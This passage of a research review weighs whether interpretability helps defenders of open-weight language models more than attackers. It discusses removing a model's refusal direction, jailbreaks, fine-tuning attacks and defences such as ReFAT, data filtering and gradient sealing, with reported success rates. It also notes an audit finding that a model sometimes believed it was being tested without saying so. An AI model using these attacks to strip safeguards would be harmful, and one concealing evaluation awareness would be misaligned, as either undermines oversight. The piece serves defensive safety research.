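The last reason is that defenders may need understanding more than attackers do. Hobbhahn considers interpretability close to essential for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, but optional for improving capabilities, where people can try changes and keep whatever scores better. Similarly, attackers can fine-tune a safeguard away without understanding it. If defenders need understanding and attackers don't, new knowledge should help defenders more, but defenders are at a disadvantage until they have it.

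The replies to the essay were mixed. Hobbhahn had suggested that Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training examples, might eventually speed up AI progress. Nanda thought any effect would be indirect because the work used toy models. Another commenter, Park, accepted the argument from necessity but doubted that the other five reasons would hold for the tools available when very capable AI arrives. Park also advised researchers to assume that an adversary has read about any tool they post online. Park meant a superintelligent AI trained on the whole internet, but the advice also applies to human attackers.

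Hobbhahn and Park both suggest restricting who sees some results. This could delay attackers, but it is too late for the refusal direction, which is already public.

### The developer moves first

One argument against a defender's advantage is that attackers have more options. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. Attackers can rewrite prompts, retrain the weights or alter the activations while the model runs. A company that hosts its model and keeps the weights private leaves attackers only the prompts, which it can filter.

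An attacker with the weights can try one method after another and needs only one to work. Suppose there are ten ways to remove a safeguard, and a developer has an independent 90% chance of blocking each. The probability of blocking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If better understanding raised each chance to 95%, that probability would rise to only about 60%.

Attackers can also use research that appears after a model's release, when the developer can no longer change existing copies. Understanding therefore favours the defender of an open-weight model only if it produces safeguards before release that withstand later attacks. Several research teams have tried to build such safeguards from knowledge of how models refuse requests or recall facts.

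### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

ReFAT, the defence that simulates direction removal during training, came from an attempt to explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat refusal. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) took successful prompts from four kinds of jailbreak and measured how each changed the model's activations. All four kinds pushed the activations away from refusal, roughly along the refusal direction. When they reset the activations along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Very different prompts therefore seem to succeed for the same reason.

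This suggested a way to train against many attacks at once with little compute. Adversarial training usually searches for a damaging prompt or change in activations, then teaches the model to resist it. ReFAT skips the search by removing the refusal direction from the activations on some harmful requests and training the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction as the model changes. R2D2, a method that searches for jailbreak prompts during training, needed about 1,700 times as many passes through the model.

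The table shows how often direction removal led to harmful answers. The middle column is for models trained on the same refusals without simulated removal.

| Model | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The comparison with ordinary training shows that extra practice at refusing explains only part of the improvement. ReFAT also reduced the success rate of GCG, the automated prompt search, from 27.1% to 13.3% on Llama and from 61.4% to 11.6% on Gemma. General knowledge scores changed by less than one point. The clearest side effect was on Mistral, where the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests it answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, though ordinary refusal training had the same effect.

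ReFAT still failed on some prompts that got the Llama model to answer in Italian or in colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from more conventional instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. They had found a mechanism shared by several attacks, but they had not measured it in every situation where the model had to refuse.

Tests by other researchers were less favourable. Fine-tuning defeated ReFAT in TAMPERBENCH, and in INSEP's comparison of defences, ReFAT models were on average slightly more harmful under attack than undefended ones. INSEP's results show that training against one form of direction removal does not guarantee protection against other attacks. They don't show that the original figures were wrong, because INSEP included different attacks.

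### Teaching longer refusals

Another defence is to make refusals more varied and substantial. Most refusals are short and begin in much the same way. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. If they are right, more variety and substance might spread the signal out.

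They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with an extended refusal that gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help and explains the ethical reasons. They also included 5,711 harmless examples, which helped preserve ordinary behaviour. They then tried many candidate refusal directions for each model and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most without making the output too incoherent. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions.

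| Model | Ordinary, before removal | Ordinary, after removal | Extended, before removal | Extended, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

Before any attack, extended refusals lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU by about one point. Direction removal then did more damage to the protected models than to the ordinary ones. It cut the protected Llama model's MMLU score from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the ordinary model lost less than a point. One would expect this if refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities.

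The activations also fit the explanation. Removing the direction reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 38% in the ordinary 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, but by only 13% in the protected one. So more of the difference between the two kinds of request must lie outside the removed direction in the protected model.

It is less clear that the length of the refusals was responsible. The protected models were trained on thousands of extra refusal examples, and the comparison models on none. A fairer control would be a model trained on short refusals to the same requests. In the ReFAT experiments, which included a control of this kind, extra refusal training barely helped Llama but more than halved the attack's success on Gemma. Some of the benefit here could therefore come from the extra training.

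The scoring may also overstate how well the defence works. An automated judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so a model that gave the harmless overview instead of refusing could still count as refusing. That would be good for safety, but it would not show that the refusal mechanism had survived.

Training models to give extended refusals required very little understanding of their internal computations. The researchers had a plausible explanation of one weakness and changed the training data to address it. Their results concern an attacker who removes one direction, so they do not show how well the models would resist fine-tuning or the removal of several directions.

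### Editing where a model looks up a fact

Work on factual knowledge tests more directly whether understanding makes a change harder to reverse. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to particular layers did not predict where an edit would work. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that this result depends on the kind of tracing. Most tracing methods identify the parts of a model that most affect its final answer, which may not be the parts that retrieve the fact.

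Suppose a model's early layers read a player's name and set a "basketball" number to 1. A later layer reads this number and produces the word "basketball". If a developer edits the later layer to produce "golf", the basketball number is still 1. When given a multiple-choice question, the model might use that number in another way and answer "basketball" again. Editing the early layers can change the number itself.

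Guo and colleagues looked for the real equivalent of those early layers by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose quickly over certain layers, which suggested that the model was retrieving the sport there. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to change the sport that Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned parts of the models chosen by other methods, usually with the same number of weights.

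Lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits placed by the other methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the original information after edits placed by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

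Classifiers trained on the activations help explain the difference. After edits placed by tracing, they could still identify the edited athletes' original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. They were much less accurate after lookup edits. The old answer could return easily after the tracing-based edits because those edits had mostly changed how the models expressed the fact.

This is close to the comparison missing from the erasure studies, because the researchers used the same type of training but varied where they made the change. It supports the claim that understanding can prevent some reversals. But the kind of understanding matters, since changing the traced locations often worked no better than updating the whole model.

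The relearning advantage appeared on only one task. On two others, choosing where to edit by mechanism made little difference to relearning. One of these changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf. Retraining a model on the correct sport for half of the basketball players could plausibly generalize to the rest, so the old knowledge was easy to recover wherever the edit had been made. The other used CounterFact, a set of general factual statements, and the models recovered little of the old knowledge after any of the edits.

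Lookup edits still did better on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions, so their benefits extended beyond facts about athletes. But the evidence concerns isolated facts. Dangerous expertise, such as the ability to plan an experiment, may have no single place where the model looks it up. An attacker could also retrain the model on everything the developer removed, instead of on half of it.

### What attackers gain from the same research

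Winninger and colleagues (2025) found in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* that knowledge of refusal mechanisms has made attacks more efficient. Attackers also had access to the research behind ReFAT, and they have access to many newer tools. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the team published trained versions for popular open models.

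The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warns that vulnerabilities found in open models can expose vulnerabilities in closed ones. For example, jailbreak prompts found by automated search on small open models sometimes work on larger proprietary ones. Someone can therefore study an open model in detail to find attacks that might work on a model whose weights they cannot see.

Defensive ideas spread the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update*, developers of closed models frequently adopt safety practices that originated in open ones.

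So the same discovery can favour defenders or attackers, depending on how a company releases its model. A provider that hosts its model may benefit when researchers publish an attack, because it can correct the model for every user, which a developer who has published the weights cannot do. Hobbhahn's argument is therefore stronger for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

### How much understanding is enough?

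"Understanding helps defenders" could mean that it helps them build a safeguard, predict how the safeguard will fail, or decide not to rely on it. Each use requires a different amount of knowledge.

Developers can build a better safeguard with surprisingly little understanding of the model. ReFAT relies on the difference between two averages, and extended refusals rely on a hypothesis about how refusals are worded. Guo and colleagues needed to know which layers retrieved a fact, but not what every neuron in those layers did. None of these developers had a complete account of the model, but each made at least one attack less effective.

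Predicting failure is much harder. A researcher can show that a safeguard has a weakness by finding one, but showing that it has no others means ruling out every other way for the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, including ways that appear only after further training. A partial explanation can't do this, because the unexplained part may contain a second mechanism.

Researchers have long hoped to find models' weaknesses by studying their mechanisms. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) demonstrated a method for doing this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using the task of predicting three-letter acronyms. Its developers hoped that such work could eventually help fix vulnerabilities without adversarial training. But completing acronyms is a narrow task with a clear right answer, and explaining how a small model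 does it is much easier than predicting every way to restore a large model's harmful behaviour.

The change of priorities at Anthropic suggests that this gap will not close soon. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce, while translating activations into text was proving easier. The company also changed its priorities because it needed to monitor its models and investigate their misbehaviour, and because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

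A description of a model's activations can help an investigator form a theory about what the model is doing, but it does not prove the theory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system uses one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the team used other methods to check this.

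Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors also work only while Anthropic controls the system, because if it published the weights, users could run the model without them. The developer of an open-weight model therefore loses some of the most practical uses of interpretability after release.

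*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still defends full understanding as a goal, arguing that it makes it much easier to work out what is really happening in a model and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful explanations. Cammarata is optimistic because of a result in image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early model were easy to interpret, but ordinary changes to the architecture raised that share to between 99% and 100%, with no change in size or training data. If large language models are as easy to interpret as this suggests, developers may one day be able to make much stronger predictions about their safeguards, though they would still have to predict how the model behaves after someone else changes it.

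Deciding not to rely on a safeguard requires the least understanding, because a single demonstrated failure can be enough. Holmov and colleagues found evidence of one such failure, in which edited models keep the old fact. A developer may not need to know the mechanism at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that worst-case risk assessments of open-weight models must consider the harm the models could do after malicious fine-tuning, and a developer can measure that harm by fine-tuning the model.

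Understanding the mechanism most clearly favours defenders before release. A developer who learns then that a safeguard only suppresses a capability can withhold the weights or remove the capability more thoroughly. An attacker gains less from the same knowledge because they could find the weakness anyway by trying to fine-tune the published model. The advantage ends at release, and it depends on the developer being willing to change the plan.

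## Which protections survive publication, and what should be tested first?

Most of the safeguards that fine-tuning defeated had left the unwanted knowledge or ability in the weights. Before training, a developer can instead remove the material that teaches it from the data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which should take longer than uncovering something it already knows.

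### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, whose questions cover related but harmless facts.

The first stage of their filter used a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier could check the rest and keep those that used the terms but weren't about the unwanted topics. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

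O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" version, they removed every document that the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. For the "weak filter" version, they applied the classifier to the final set and removed 5.0% of it. They repeated some documents when training the filtered models so that all the models trained for equally long.

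Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder test, in which models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology, though removing so much text may have had effects that these benchmarks miss.

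The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics, more than ten times as much as models protected after training had withstood. Circuit breaking, one of those later protections, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It quickly stopped working even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' scores. This would be expected if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

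Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading a particular research abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure how widely that applies. Human experts search for technical information better than novices do, and nobody has tested whether a model with technical knowledge has the same advantage over one without it.

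Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic or compliant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, while being rude or obliging requires no particular facts.

### How durable is missing knowledge?

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a lot compared with what other safeguards withstand, but it is still not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could repeat the fine-tuning from *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over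 $200,000.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is easy to get. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict properties of proteins, and removed all viral proteins from some models' training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

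The filter's effect also varied between virus families. In the largest model, most of the lost ability to predict viral mutations was for retroviruses, and almost none was for the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the filter worked against viruses in general.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make it harder to add missing knowledge to a model. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents for occasional steps of gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict them badly. For comparison, they applied the erasure method RMU to a model already trained on the filtered data, and trained another model with a filter that hides individual medical tokens. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model needed to train on before it predicted such text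 as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training increased the fine-tuning needed to recover the suppressed material about 20-fold in the largest model, with little effect on general text. The suppression used gradient ascent, a crude method that left recoverable traces in Kodama and colleagues' small networks when they applied it after training, so the timing seems to matter a great deal. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. On medical questions, suppression had also lost its advantage over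 token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

The figures for filtering alone look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because of the measure used. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer questions about specific facts. The models were also much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge explains the *Deep Ignorance* results at all. Some weights affect a model's output only through their product. If two such weights are 2 and 3, replacing them with 20 and 0.3 leaves the product at 6, but the model now learns at a different speed. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so one step moves the product by an amount proportional to 2² +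 3² = 13 for the original pair and 20² + 0.3² ≈ 400 for the new pair.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the published *Deep Ignorance* models this way, which did not change their answers, then fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
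| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

A rescaled unfiltered model can therefore look about as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. Their results do not fully support this conclusion, because the rescaled filtered model scored six points below the unfiltered one on questions outside its training set. Their attack was also much shorter than the original 10,000 steps and used a simple form of gradient descent. Rescaling may affect other forms differently.

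Their mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose the right answer always equals the input, and a model multiplies its input by 0. Its output contains no information about the answer, yet a single training step can change the multiplier to 1. So a model can provably lack some knowledge and still learn it quickly.

Filtering can also fail before anyone attacks the model. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggest that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic. Some dangerous skills may be impossible to separate from useful ones. For example, breaking into computer systems takes the same knowledge as defending them.

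### Can safer pretraining protect refusals?

Developers can also use the training data to shape how a model responds to harmful requests. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compares versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, pretrained with different safety measures. All but one used only text that a classifier had rated safe. Some added unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags marking harmful text, or example refusals.

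The experimenters removed one refusal direction from each version and counted refusals on 50 harmful prompts. The version with only rewritten passages refused the most before the removal but lost many of its refusals afterward. Versions that also had tags or example refusals lost fewer, and the version with every measure hardly changed. This fits the idea that varied training spreads safety across more of the model.

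The study also describes training on refusals alone as fragile, but none of the pretraining versions it lists was a test of that. Its attack may also have been weak, since it removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model, while Russinovich easily removed them from Qwen3-14B. The results therefore show which measures helped against one simple edit, and a stronger edit or fine-tuning might still defeat all of them.

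### Can developers block the learning itself?

If developers cannot keep new data away from a released model, they might try to stop the model from learning from it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method. The paper assumes an attacker who has the full weights and some data from a forbidden subject, and who can choose how to train the model. The attack succeeds only if the model learns the subject and remains useful for other things. The defender has examples from the same subject but has not seen the attacker's data.

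The method relies on gates, the parts of an MLP that control how strongly a signal passes through. Training can change a gate's weights only in proportion to the gate's slope, which is how much its output responds to a small change in its input. In the models tested, the slope is 0.5 when the input is zero but only about 0.05 in size when the input is −4. Li and colleagues briefly train a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to see which gates become more active. Then, in the original model, they push those gates' inputs far below zero on that subject, so that later training has little effect on the gates.

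The test used TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, and models that had never seen the forbidden authors. The table shows, as a percentage score, how much of the forbidden text the models could reproduce after five passes through the attacker's data. "Best alternative" is the lowest score among eight other defences.

| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
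| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

The benefits were small, and sealing did not help on two of the six models. Sealing did much better on Qwen3.5 9B, scoring 45.1, when the defender and the attacker had exactly the same data, but a real defender could not count on that.

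Sealing looked stronger on hazardous knowledge that a model already had. After an attack, the sealed version of Zephyr-7B answered 34.1% of the biology questions correctly, and the undefended version 65.4%. But a version treated with RMU scored 34.8% on the same test. Retraining had undone much of RMU's effect in other experiments, so this attack was probably too mild to separate a strong defence from a weak one.

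Fine-tuning also partly reopened the gates. On Qwen3.5 2B, ten passes through the attacker's data reversed about 70% of the reduction in the gates' average slope. All the attacks used ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well sealing would resist an attacker who deliberately tried to reopen the gates first.

### How detailed does the developer's understanding need to be?

Filtering relies on a simple causal claim that a model cannot learn specific facts from documents it never sees. O'Brien and colleagues could test this by training similar models with and without those documents. They did not need to know which layers store facts about viruses, and they leave open how a lack of knowledge is reflected inside a model. Gradient sealing relies on a far more detailed account, down to individual gates, but there is much less evidence that it works.

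So a coarse understanding of where a capability comes from may be more useful than knowing how the network computes it. But it does not let developers predict how quickly a model will learn the missing facts later, as Rosati and colleagues show. It also does not let them rule out that a model could piece together a dangerous capability from harmless documents, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

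### What to test before release

Ordinary fine-tuning is a sensible first test because it takes little compute, and if the safeguard clearly fails, further tests may be unnecessary. If a small amount of training restores the capability, the developer should plan the release as if the safeguard were not there.

Passing that test means much less. Casper and colleagues note that research on tampering has mostly studied fine-tuning, although merging models, removing weights and storing weights less precisely can also damage safety. Existing toolkits such as TAMPERBENCH do not yet cover the full range of tampering methods. A developer with limited resources could start with attacks that work in different ways, because a safeguard designed for one attack, such as SEAM for fine-tuning, can fail against another. Tests should also combine attacks, because the strongest defences in *Deep Ignorance*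 failed only when fine-tuning was combined with information in the prompt.

At least one tester should know exactly how the safeguard works and design an attack against it. Decoy directions, for example, gave much less protection against an attacker who adapted to them. For safeguards that slow down learning, Rosati and colleagues' results suggest also testing the model in whichever equivalent form learns fastest, since an attacker can choose that form too.

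Testers should also run each attack on the unmodified model to measure how much protection the safeguard adds. Running it on a model that never had the capability, where one exists, helps distinguish knowledge the safeguard hid from knowledge the attack taught. Casper and colleagues also point out that studies measure attacks in steps, tokens, computing power or effort, which makes results hard to compare. The number of steps can be especially misleading. As O'Brien and colleagues observe, anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so the data and expertise required may be a better guide to who could carry out the attack.

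If the original weights are public, the developer should also check what others could learn from the weight difference, for instance by running TRACER on their own edit. This check matters most when the target is a secret.

Few developers report tests like these. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. They found that six had documentation about choosing training data for safety, but only gpt-oss had a reported test of what happens when someone tampers with the model. They found no mention of training for resistance to tampering or releasing the model in stages. Some developers may have done these things without reporting them.

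A staged release gives developers a chance to find problems while they can still change their plans. They might first give access to a small group, or offer fine-tuning on their own servers and watch what people try to do. They could also publish most of the layers and keep the rest on a server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this is for large ones.

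### What to publish with the model

Casper and colleagues argue that developers should be open about their methods and tests as well as their weights. *Deep Ignorance* is a good example of the benefits, because O'Brien and colleagues released their code and both the filtered and unfiltered models, which allowed Rosati and colleagues to challenge the paper's main conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, which attackers could have used as a ready-made training set.

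Publishing both the filtered and unfiltered models carried little risk because they were less capable than other open models of similar size. Publishing both versions of a leading model would defeat the purpose of filtering, since an attacker could use the unfiltered one. The developer could instead publish the method and let selected auditors test both versions. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors. In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that certain data was not used in training, but this currently takes far too much computation for large models.

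How much a published method helps attackers depends on the safeguard. An attacker who knows how a knowledge edit works can use its equation to find the subject that was edited. If a developer discloses that it filtered virology out of the training data, attackers learn mainly which subject to teach the model, and they still have to find the data. Disclosure therefore weakens filtering less than it weakens most of the alternatives.

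The same tests are useful for models that a company does not intend to publish, because weights can leak. If the company relied on monitors and filters to control a dangerous capability, anyone who obtained the weights would have the capability without those safeguards.

Filtering could limit the damage if the weights are stolen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run a filtered model and give trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive information, which the model can read when needed. Someone who stole only the weights would get a model without that knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues describe confining the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights. Trusted users get the full model, and everyone else gets a version with those weights removed. This approach is more exposed to a leak because the full version has to exist somewhere.
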